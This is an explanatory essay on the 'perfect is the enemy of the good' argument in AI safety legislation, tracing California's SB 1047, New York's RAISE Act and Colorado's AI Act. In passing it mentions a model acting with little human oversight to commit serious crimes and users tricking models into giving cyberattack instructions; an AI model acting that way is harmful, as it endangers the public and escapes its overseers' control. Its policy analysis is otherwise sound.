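# "The perfect is the enemy of the good" in debates over AI legislation

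## The maxim and California's SB 1047

The proverb "the perfect is the enemy of the good" means that people who hold out for the best option can lose a good one. In debates over AI legislation, it comes up when a safety bill has faults that its own supporters admit, and legislators who want AI safety law must choose between voting for it and waiting for a better one. The best-known test case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable AI models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and others supported it roughly on the grounds that it had faults but no better bill was on offer. It passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

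### The proverb and its wording

The saying is older than its English form. Around 1726 Montesquieu wrote in the *Pensées* that "le mieux est le mortel ennemi du bien". Voltaire made it famous and credited it to a wise Italian. According to WIST's online *Quotations about perfectionism*, Voltaire quoted the Italian proverb ("il meglio è l'inimico del bene") as early as 1743, in a letter to the Duc de Richelieu. He quoted it again in 1770, in *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie*, and put it into French verse in 1772, in the opening lines of "La Bégueule".

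The French version of the maxim uses *le mieux*, which means "the better" or "the best", and neither it nor the Italian contains the word "perfect". No legislature will ever vote on a perfect AI bill, so the maxim is right almost by definition about anyone who waits for one. But legislatures do sometimes reject a bill and pass a better one a year or two later, so waiting for a better bill can succeed. An even chance of a bill three times as good is worth more than the certainty of the modest one, provided the delay does little harm. If the delay does serious harm, or the odds are poor, the modest bill is the better choice. Robert Watson-Watt, the British radar pioneer, based his own version of the advice on delay: take the third best, because the second best comes too late and the best never comes. Anyone who starts from the French wording has to think about timing and odds, which are easy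 to overlook in the English wording.

The maxim also applies only if the available option is good. It is no answer to opponents who believe that a bill would do more harm than passing nothing, because they are not demanding a perfect bill.

The proverb often appears alongside an accusation that is easily confused with it, the "nirvana fallacy". The name goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969). In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Demsetz complains that much public policy economics presents the choice "as between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He wanted economists to compare real arrangements, all of them flawed, with one another. He thought that those who compare with an ideal are more prone to believe that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free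 and that people could be different from what they are.

The fallacy is an error of comparison, while the maxim is advice about what to do, and either can occur without the other. A senator who votes against an AI bill because it would not stop every dangerous model commits the fallacy, since no bill would. A senator who votes no because a stronger bill is already drafted and looks likely to pass next year is comparing two real options, which Demsetz would not object to. The maxim still applies to that vote, because the stronger bill may not pass.

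### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Other state laws on AI mostly dealt with harmful outputs, such as misinformation or discrimination. SB 1047, as Scott Kohler noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), focused mainly on how companies develop their models.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. The most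 advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the required computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18. The committee described the bill's targets as models not yet known to exist.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". It defined these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight and doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

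Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the safety plan at the center of the bill. The plan had to specify how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, the developer had to assess the model further and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

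Most of these duties required developers to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would take, with no fixed list of steps. To judge whether a developer had done so, a court could consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The California Legislature made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good plan would help a developer in court but would not guarantee that it won.

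The shutdown requirement caused more alarm than its final wording justified. It covered training and the copies that a developer controlled, but not copies that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own hardware.

Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General that included an assessment of the risk that the company's safety plan might fail. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees and contractors could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. This protection extended to warnings about models below the bill's thresholds, even where the employer had broken no law. The bill also required data center operators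 to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The bill made the Attorney General responsible for enforcement. It gave injured members of the public no new right to sue, but left their existing rights intact. Employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction. For the most serious violations, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

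### What changed between February and August

Most of the amendments moved the bill toward its critics' position, but one important change in June mostly went the other way. Earlier drafts had exempted developers from the bill's main duties if they certified that a planned model would have no hazardous capabilities. The original version, which the law firm Foley & Lardner described in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, called this a "positive safety determination"; by June it was called the "limited duty exemption". Developers had to make the judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a catch-22. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing made little sense, and also objected that a bill premised on the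 danger of very large models should not exempt some of them entirely. Its amendments removed the exemption, and the final text has no equivalent. Opponents lost a provision they had attacked as unworkable, and every developer of a covered model now had to write a plan and assess the model's risks. The committee also made outside audits compulsory, where the earlier draft had only offered optional accreditation for auditors.

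The larger package of amendments came on August 15, after the AI company Anthropic sent Wiener a letter proposing changes. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the new terms.

The simplest change concerned perjury. Under the earlier version, an executive who falsely certified compliance risked a criminal penalty. Calvin's list removes that penalty and renames the certification a "statement of compliance", and the final text does not mention perjury. Existing law on documents submitted to public agencies still applied to false statements.

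The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was harder to assess. The June version required the safety plan to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required the plan to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one. This shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct, so a company that took every sensible precaution and still built something dangerous might fail the June standard but meet the final one. Calvin justified the change by arguing that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, and pointed out that reasonable care is already the most common standard in liability law. The final text kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and did not qualify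 it with any reference to care.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the beginning, did not find the new standard clearer. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called the compliance standards "murky." One of his examples was the clause on models that provide "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. He argued that users could trick nearly any model of the day into doing that, depending on how a court interpreted "precise." He had hoped that a good safety plan would largely decide whether a developer was liable, as he understood Anthropic to have proposed, but the final bill made the plan one of several considerations.

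The August package also abolished the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors, charged fees and advised the Attorney General. It gave three of the division's jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. It kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the June amendments had created to supervise the division, and expanded it from five members to nine. Ball thought the division still existed "in all but name", which is about half right. The agency would write the rules and guidance, but neither could take effect without the board's approval. Developers also had a duty to consider the guidance, so it would have influenced them in practice. However, the package removed the fees, the accreditation scheme and the annual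 review of certifications by a specialist office.

The August amendments removed the state's power to fine a developer heavily for a violation that had not yet caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, such as a careless safety plan. In the June version, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation whether or not anyone had been hurt, while injunctions, damages and shutdown orders required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text attached that condition to the large penalties instead, so a violation had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before harm occurred, although accounts of the bill often say the amendments ruled out such suits. Calvin noted, however, that under California law, an injunction requires a threat of irreparable injury.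 Smaller penalties, for auditors and data center operators, did not depend on harm. The final text also based the large fines on the cost of computing power alone, rather than the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

After these concessions, Ball still called the bill "fundamentally flawed", and Kohler reported that some advocates now regarded it as a watered-down compromise.

### The votes and the veto

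The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day, by 30 to 9. These counts come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's press releases differ slightly, with 49 to 15 for the Assembly vote in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 for the final Senate vote. Opposition in the Senate grew from one member to nine over the summer, while Wiener made substantial concessions to critics.

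The bill reached Governor Newsom on September 9. He returned it unsigned with *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated September 29. The legislature did not override the veto, and California had no law on the safety of frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) until SB 53 in 2025.

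## The argument for passing an imperfect AI bill

American supporters of SB 1047, and of the RAISE Act that followed it in New York in 2025, mostly made the maxim's argument in their own words. Ryan Turnbull, a Canadian member of Parliament, used the maxim itself while questioning a witness about AI legislation. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, he spoke of "perfection being the enemy of the good" and said that Canada needed to pass a law "in order to have something" and would then probably have to keep updating it.

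Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that nobody who is serious about a problem can reject an available positive step in favor of a utopian one that isn't available. Aaronson is a computer scientist who had just returned from two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the RAISE Act, would have preferred a federal law, but he told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists" (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

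The reasoning behind these remarks has four premises:

1. The bill is better than no law.
2. No better bill is likely soon.
3. Rejecting the bill will bring no law, or a worse one.
4. Legislators can fix the bill's flaws later.

### Better than no law

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, defended the bill even though he was very unhappy with it. He wrote *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* just after the August 2024 amendments, which he said broke his heart. He regretted the loss of the perjury penalty, the new state agency and the stricter "reasonable assurance" standard, and he feared that rich companies would easily defeat "reasonable care". He also thought the bill could now do almost nothing until after a disaster. That overstates the change, since injunctions remained possible.

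Marcus supported the bill anyway, mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that AI developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary liability law, but that the law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. A statute would make them aware of that duty. Marcus also valued the whistleblower protections, and thought the bill would be worth having if it made even one company think harder about what it was doing.

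Zvi Mowshowitz also reached this verdict. He would have liked a stronger bill, but he thought the amendments had reduced its drawbacks more than its benefits and had preserved its central contribution, making companies publish their safety plans. He judged the RAISE Act in much the same way, calling it "insufficient on its own but an important improvement upon the status quo" in *RTFB the RAISE Act*.

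The most closely watched judgment of SB 1047 came from Anthropic, which would have had to comply with it. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted in Herbert Lin, 2024, *California's AI safety bill is under fire*). The letter did not endorse the bill. Amodei thought the legislature had gone about halfway toward the changes Anthropic wanted; Mowshowitz, who went through the company's list, put it at three quarters or more. Anthropic had helped shape the bill, so its letter is better evidence that the costs were tolerable than that the benefits were large.

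Many people rejected this premise, and Mowshowitz accepted that some had good reasons. He wrote that a person who thinks future AI models will not cause catastrophes should oppose a bill to prevent AI catastrophes, and so should a principled libertarian who expects nearly all regulation to backfire and sees nothing exceptional about AI.

### No better bill in sight

OpenAI's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that Congress, not California, should regulate the most capable models. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would have been "first best", but he did not expect Congress to pass a comparable bill any time soon, whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump won the 2024 election. He said he would be happy to be wrong if Congress did pass one that superseded California's.

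By the following summer, there was more evidence for this pessimism. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Peter Salib (2025) pointed out that Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's mild executive order on AI and that Vice President JD Vance had publicly dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no safety rules to replace them. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is skeptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is horrible. For this reason, he supported the RAISE Act, arguing that anyone who gives up a decent bill for a random one from Congress should expect a worse result.

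All of this concerns Congress, and nothing about Trump or Vance stops a state legislature from returning with a better bill. Mowshowitz saw no plausible way that defeating SB 1047 would lead to one, partly because the people who wanted to "get it right" never said what that would involve. Aaronson agreed, and argued that Senator Wiener had already consulted nearly everyone and revised the bill accordingly. Neither man offered much evidence for these forecasts about California politics beyond the quality of the bill and the lack of concrete alternatives.

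Supporters also thought there was little time to wait for a better bill. Mowshowitz noted that the leading companies expected human-level AI within three to five years, which he counted as one to three product cycles. Salib observed that language models had gone from being useless curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years, the length of one presidential term.

### What rejection would bring

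Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, published his article while the bill was on Newsom's desk. He called the industry's objections serious enough that the bill would very likely need further amendment. But the governor could only sign or veto it, and Lin expected opponents to treat a veto as proof that they had been right. Having no regulation suited them, so they would have little reason to help write a substitute. Marcus feared that defeat would also discourage the other side, because people would conclude that Big Tech always wins and nobody would try again.

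Mowshowitz worried instead that, without a modest law, the first serious AI disaster would lead to loud demands for action, and that legislators, hurried and knowing little about what the companies had been doing, would pass something much harsher and worse designed. After the veto, he conceded in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that supporters might in theory return with a better version of the same approach, if they did so before "something far worse fills the void".

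Lin and Marcus predicted too little regulation, while Mowshowitz predicted too much of the wrong kind. Both fears can be reasonable, since one outcome could follow the other, but they persuade different people. A company that wants no rules would welcome Lin's scenario, so only Mowshowitz's gives it a reason to accept SB 1047.

### Fixing the flaws later

Aaronson wrote in reply to a reader that a better bill can always be passed later, once somebody works out what it should contain. The reader had gone further, arguing that first attempts at regulation are generally bad and that legislators can only improve by practicing.

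Lin explained why anyone would bother to repair an imperfect law. Before a bill passes, a company that dislikes it can spend its money on defeating it. Once the bill is law, the company has to comply with every badly drafted clause, so it has a reason to propose better ones. Lin therefore wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047 and openly invite its opponents to help correct it. On this view, a good law is more likely if the bill is enacted than if it is vetoed.

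Lin's mechanism works better for clauses that companies find too strict or too vague than for clauses that are too weak, which companies have much less reason to repair. Companies can also lobby for repeal, or for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides the state's. Marcus's complaints about SB 1047 were nearly all about weakness, so he could not have counted on the industry to help fix them.

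New York revisited its law quickly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes amendments that matched the act's main requirements to California's and created an oversight office.

### Frazier's objections to the RAISE Act

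Salib wrote his essay partly in answer to Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*. Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, shared the bill's aim of preventing catastrophes but made four main objections to its methods:

- **Fines.** A maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones would be a cost of doing business for the largest companies, but could ruin a smaller one.
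- **Enforcement.** The attorney general's office, short of staff and technical expertise, might go after the smallest developers because they have the fewest lawyers.
- **Vagueness.** Nobody agrees on which protections are "reasonable" or reduce risk "appropriately", so judges with little training in AI would decide, and later courts might feel bound by their early mistakes.
- **Auditors.** The bill required an annual independent audit, and there were too few people qualified to do one.

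Salib replied that these points, which he did not call false, easily become objections "that would apply to literally any law". Every statute contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one.

The reply is strongest against the complaint about vagueness. When nobody knows which precautions are best, a fixed list would probably be wrong, and a flexible standard lets companies adapt as they learn. The reply doesn't resolve Frazier's worry about early rulings, because that worry is a reason to doubt that flaws can be fixed later. It does answer most of the complaint about enforcement. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so even the smallest of them could afford lawyers.

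This argument does not answer the complaint about fines. When its sponsors introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March, the maximum fine was 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $100 million would have risked a $5 million fine for a first violation, and one that had spent $2 billion would have risked $100 million. The version that the New York State Senate passed in June set the same $10 million maximum for both developers. The final text tied the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court could have fined a small company less than the maximum, but it could not have fined a very large one enough to hurt it.

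The complaint about auditors was also specific, and the legislature had already addressed it by dropping the March text's annual audit requirement from the June text. Salib, writing after the bill passed, still listed annual audits among its requirements.

Frazier therefore had at least one good objection that could not be made against every law, though it did not necessarily justify a veto. Under Salib's test, an opponent should be able to describe a better law and give some reason to expect it. Proportional fines meet the first condition, but Frazier preferred a federal system and gave little reason to think that Congress would enact a good one.

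The test assumes that the bill is better than nothing, but Frazier concluded that the bill risked "doing more harm than good". If he was right, he didn't need to offer an alternative. Salib answered that serious harm to the industry was hard to imagine, because the bill let companies choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see which premises matter most. Let no law be worth 0, the bill *b*, and a better law *g*. If the legislature passes the bill, there is a chance *r* that it later improves it into the better law. If it rejects the bill, there is a chance *s* of getting the better law instead and a chance *w* of getting a worse one that does harm *h*. Then:

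- Passing is worth *b* + *r*(*g* − *b*).
- Rejecting is worth *sg* − *wh*.

If *b* = 4, *g* = 10, *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5, *w* = 0.2 and *h* = 5, passing is worth 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 and rejecting is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the legislature should pass the bill. If instead the law could never be improved (*r* = 0), a better one was likely after a rejection (*s* = 0.7), and there was no danger of a worse one (*w* = 0), passing would be worth 4 and rejecting 7, so the legislature should reject the bill.

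In the first case, the whole advantage of passing comes from the chance of repair. If *r* is 0 and the other values stay the same, the two choices tie at 4. Rearranging the formulas shows that rejecting wins only if (*s* − *r*)*g* is greater than *b*(1 − *r*) + *wh*. For rejection to win against a bill that is better than nothing, a better law has to be more likely after rejection than after passage, and by a fair margin. With the first set of numbers, *s* would have to exceed 0.62. If Lin is right that enactment makes a good law more likely, *r* is larger than *s*, and passing such a bill wins whatever the other values are.

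That result doesn't hold if the bill is harmful. With *b* = −2, *g* = 10, *r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *w* = 0, passing is worth 0.4 and rejecting is worth 1, even though a better law is unlikely either way. This is roughly Frazier's position.

The formulas also leave out the effect of delay. If waiting halved the value of the better law in the second case, because the danger arrived before that law did, rejecting the bill would be worth 3.5 and passing it would become the better choice.

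### Where the argument does not apply

The argument for passing an imperfect bill applies to the final vote. While a bill is still in committee, criticism is how it improves, and supporters of SB 1047 criticized it too. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation*, Mowshowitz defended the bill in May 2024 but described two drafting problems. The original developer of a model stayed responsible for it no matter how much further training someone else did. The bill also judged a model's danger by comparing its users with people who had no access to any covered model, a comparison that would become unrealistic as such models spread. He proposed a fix for each problem, and the final bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent enough on further training.

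Transformer explained that New York's governor can in effect ask for amendments after both houses have passed a bill. Newsom had no such option in California in September 2024, so "take it or leave it" described his choice better than Hochul's.

The argument does not favor every AI bill. In the same summer as SB 1047, California's legislature considered AB 3211. An early version would have required watermarks on AI-generated content and labels on content of all kinds, and Mowshowitz thought it was terrible. Amendments in August limited the bill to images, video and audio and removed many of the labeling requirements. He called the result a vast improvement but still opposed it because he thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. He also thought legislators could safely act a little late on deepfakes, but not on catastrophic risks. OpenAI supported AB 3211 but opposed SB 1047 on the grounds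 that Congress should handle the issue, a combination Mowshowitz found hard to believe.

A bill can also be worth passing as a state law but not as a federal one. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that backing SB 53 or the RAISE Act crowded out nothing stronger, because neither was competing with another bill. As a state law, SB 53 only has to be better than having no law in California, but a federal version that overrode state laws would also have to be better than the stronger laws that other states had passed or might pass. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that SB 53 requires no outside verification and sets no minimum for what a company must promise, so a company could publish a plan to do essentially nothing.

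## The objections: lasting bad precedents and false reassurance

Some critics of imperfect AI bills expect a flawed law to become entrenched. They expect its definitions, duties and agencies to persist and other states to copy them, so that the promised repairs never come. Other critics expect a weak law to do too little while leading everyone to believe the problem is solved. In 2024 the technology industry worried mostly about entrenchment. Governor Newsom wrote about false reassurance when he vetoed SB 1047.

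### How a flawed law could last

Legislators often start from another state's text, so a poor definition can spread before anyone has tried it. The main sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, said a Connecticut bill, which itself failed, had influenced the law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, traced the law further back, to model legislation written by Workday, an HR technology company. Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado.

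Investors also feared that other states would copy SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that it would "set a precedent for other states" and have effects well beyond the United States. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI. Better drafting could not have met this objection, because Midha opposed the principle that developers answer for the models they build, and the maxim gives someone who rejects that principle no reason to support the bill.

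Agencies can also stretch a law after it passes. Colorado's newer statute on automated decisions left a good deal for the state's Department of Law to decide. It requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data they used. The department spent the autumn of 2026 writing the rules, and its October draft would have required companies to name their sources, including specific data brokers, schools and employers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this went beyond the statute. But the Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, and "sources" can plausibly mean named sources. Meanwhile, EPIC, a privacy organization, and two other advocacy groups were pressing the department for stronger rules.

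SB 1047 would have required an audit every year, giving auditors a financial reason to defend the requirement whether or not audits made anyone safer. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, warned that vague rules encourage vested interests to lobby for changes that raise the cost of compliance, and that open-source teams without revenue cannot pay for lobbyists, auditors and lawyers. Midha likewise expected large companies to shape the definitions in their own favor. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect to profit from it.

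Finally, courts have to settle what vague terms mean, and the lawsuits cost money. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that nobody could reliably work out the "average market price" of computing power, on which the bill's cost threshold depended, so developers would be "subject to regulatory whim". Such lawsuits hurt young companies far more than old ones. This was a serious objection to the first draft of SB 1047, which had no cost threshold, but a much weaker one to the final bill, which, like the RAISE Act, covered only developers that could afford lawyers.

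### Ball and Mowshowitz on enforcement

Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz argued over much of this in February 2024, within days of the bill's introduction. Ball's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* began with the definitions, which he thought revealed most about what a bill's drafters intended. The first draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model of similar performance, however little it cost to train. Ball concluded that the bill could in effect outlaw new open-source models.

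Mowshowitz replied in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that at most three existing models would qualify, none of them open. He also thought Ball's way of reading the bill was unrealistic. He wrote that critics of AI rules assume "we enforce our laws as written, reliably and without discretion", and that if this were true, everyone would be in jail within the week.

In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball answered that he knew of no other practical way to analyze a bill, particularly one on a subject with so little case law. He said officials do enforce plenty of law to the letter, as in the building of American nuclear plants. He accepted part of Mowshowitz's point, but argued that if officials do enforce laws selectively, the question becomes "whose discretion is decisive". Officials of both parties follow political currents, and Ball expected AI to become more political. He therefore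 thought it a mistake to defend a badly drafted law on the grounds that the people applying it would probably share one's priorities. One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly feared that the bill would let "Lina Khan types" (after the combative head of the Federal Trade Commission) sue any AI company in California for anything.

Ball correctly predicted that open models would soon match GPT-4. By March 2025, models with downloadable weights from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were on lists of the world's most capable. The nuclear comparison is weaker, since a nuclear plant needs a federal license, while SB 1047 let developers write their own safety plans. Mowshowitz had no real answer about discretion in that exchange, and the problem has come up again in Colorado. When businesses asked for more time to comply with the new rules, the attorney general's office offered to concentrate on "egregious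 and intentional violations" and otherwise use appropriate discretion. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement is not legally binding.

Ball's literal reading was still useful, because reading a bill as harshly as possible is a good way to find what needs changing while legislators can still change it, even if it poorly predicts what officials will do. He objected that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked prison for perjury, though he conceded that perjury normally requires a knowing lie. The final bill contained neither the perjury penalty nor the clause on models of similar performance.

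### Good precedents and the cost of inaction

If bad rules persist and spread, good ones should too. One contributor to the online discussion *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* valued these bills mainly for establishing what the government should regulate (very large training runs) and what it should try to prevent (catastrophes). In this view, stricter rules could follow once outside auditors were able to tell whether a model was dangerous. The person who asked the question doubted that either law would do much by itself. Both could be right, in which case the laws' value would depend almost entirely on what legislators add later.

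Investors also seem not to have believed the direst forecasts about SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander checked how four large technology stocks, including Nvidia and Microsoft, responded to the veto. They rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of any damage investors expected from the bill. Startups have no share price, but Nvidia, which sells them chips, rose by less than the index.

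A veto can also set a precedent. Newsom wanted use-based regulation, meaning rules on particular applications of AI. Mowshowitz expected such rules to be terrible for everyone, and he described Ball as even more apprehensive. California already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, a requirement Ball called no way to run a civilized economy. The economist Samuel Hammond predicted that opponents of SB 1047 would regret refusing a narrow bill.

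After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), warned that early decisions create "enduring path dependencies". Its main example was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program got into 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about the weaknesses for years, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet became commercial the flaws were locked in.

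This is a reason to get the first rules right, but also a reason not to wait, because "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Bommasani and colleagues added that having no AI statute does not mean having no oversight. Prosecutors charged the student under a general computer crime law, and courts will likewise apply existing law to AI. They took no position on any bill. Their example is more about network engineering than legislation, so it shows that early choices can be hard to reverse, but not that early AI statutes will be.

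In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) go further on the harm of inaction. Programmers call it "technical debt" when messy code shipped to meet a deadline slows their later work. Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" for government's similar habit of stretching old laws to cover new technology instead of passing suitable ones. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Officials exercised the sort of discretion Ball feared, even though no new AI safety statute had passed.

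Ramzanali and Lenhart want more legislation, including a new expert agency, although their phrase "regulatory debt" sounds like an argument against imperfect bills. They think laws covering only a few frontier companies may be necessary now, though "wholly incomplete". Someone could extend the metaphor to hasty statutes, but it could then be used to defend them as well as criticize them, because the programmer who coined "technical debt" thought some of it worth taking on, provided the team repaid it.

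### Colorado's attempt to pass now and fix later

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, shows what fixing an imperfect law after passing it can involve. The act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It imposed duties on companies that used AI to make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or housing.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on May 17, 2024. In a letter to lawmakers, he said he signed it "with reservations" and urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and about a patchwork of state laws. But he had told reporters that the February 2026 start date left "ample time for any improvements". Scherer, on the other side, thought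 the enforcement weak and the small-business exemption far too broad, but still called the bill as good as could be hoped for given its origins.

The improvements were hard to agree on. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports that legislators agreed on no substantive changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session that August. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists involved in the debate there. Rodriguez announced a deal on a Sunday night that would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and the companies using their systems shared liability. Technology groups rejected it, according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's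 AI law*. Rodriguez then reduced his bill to a postponement, which Polis signed on August 28. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) gives the new start date as June 30, 2026.

The act did not take effect on that date either. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the original that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

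Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists among the main changes. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role and say how to correct inaccurate data. These duties start on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) mentions that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them. At the beginning of December 2026, neither version of the law had taken effect.

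A flawed AI law can be fixed, or at least replaced. In 2024 R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* warned that Colorado's AI act could "open the floodgates" to over-regulation across the country, but two years later the state itself had abandoned the act. The replacement still regulates "consequential decisions" and relies on the attorney general, so parts of the original persisted, but this is a milder kind of entrenchment than the critics feared.

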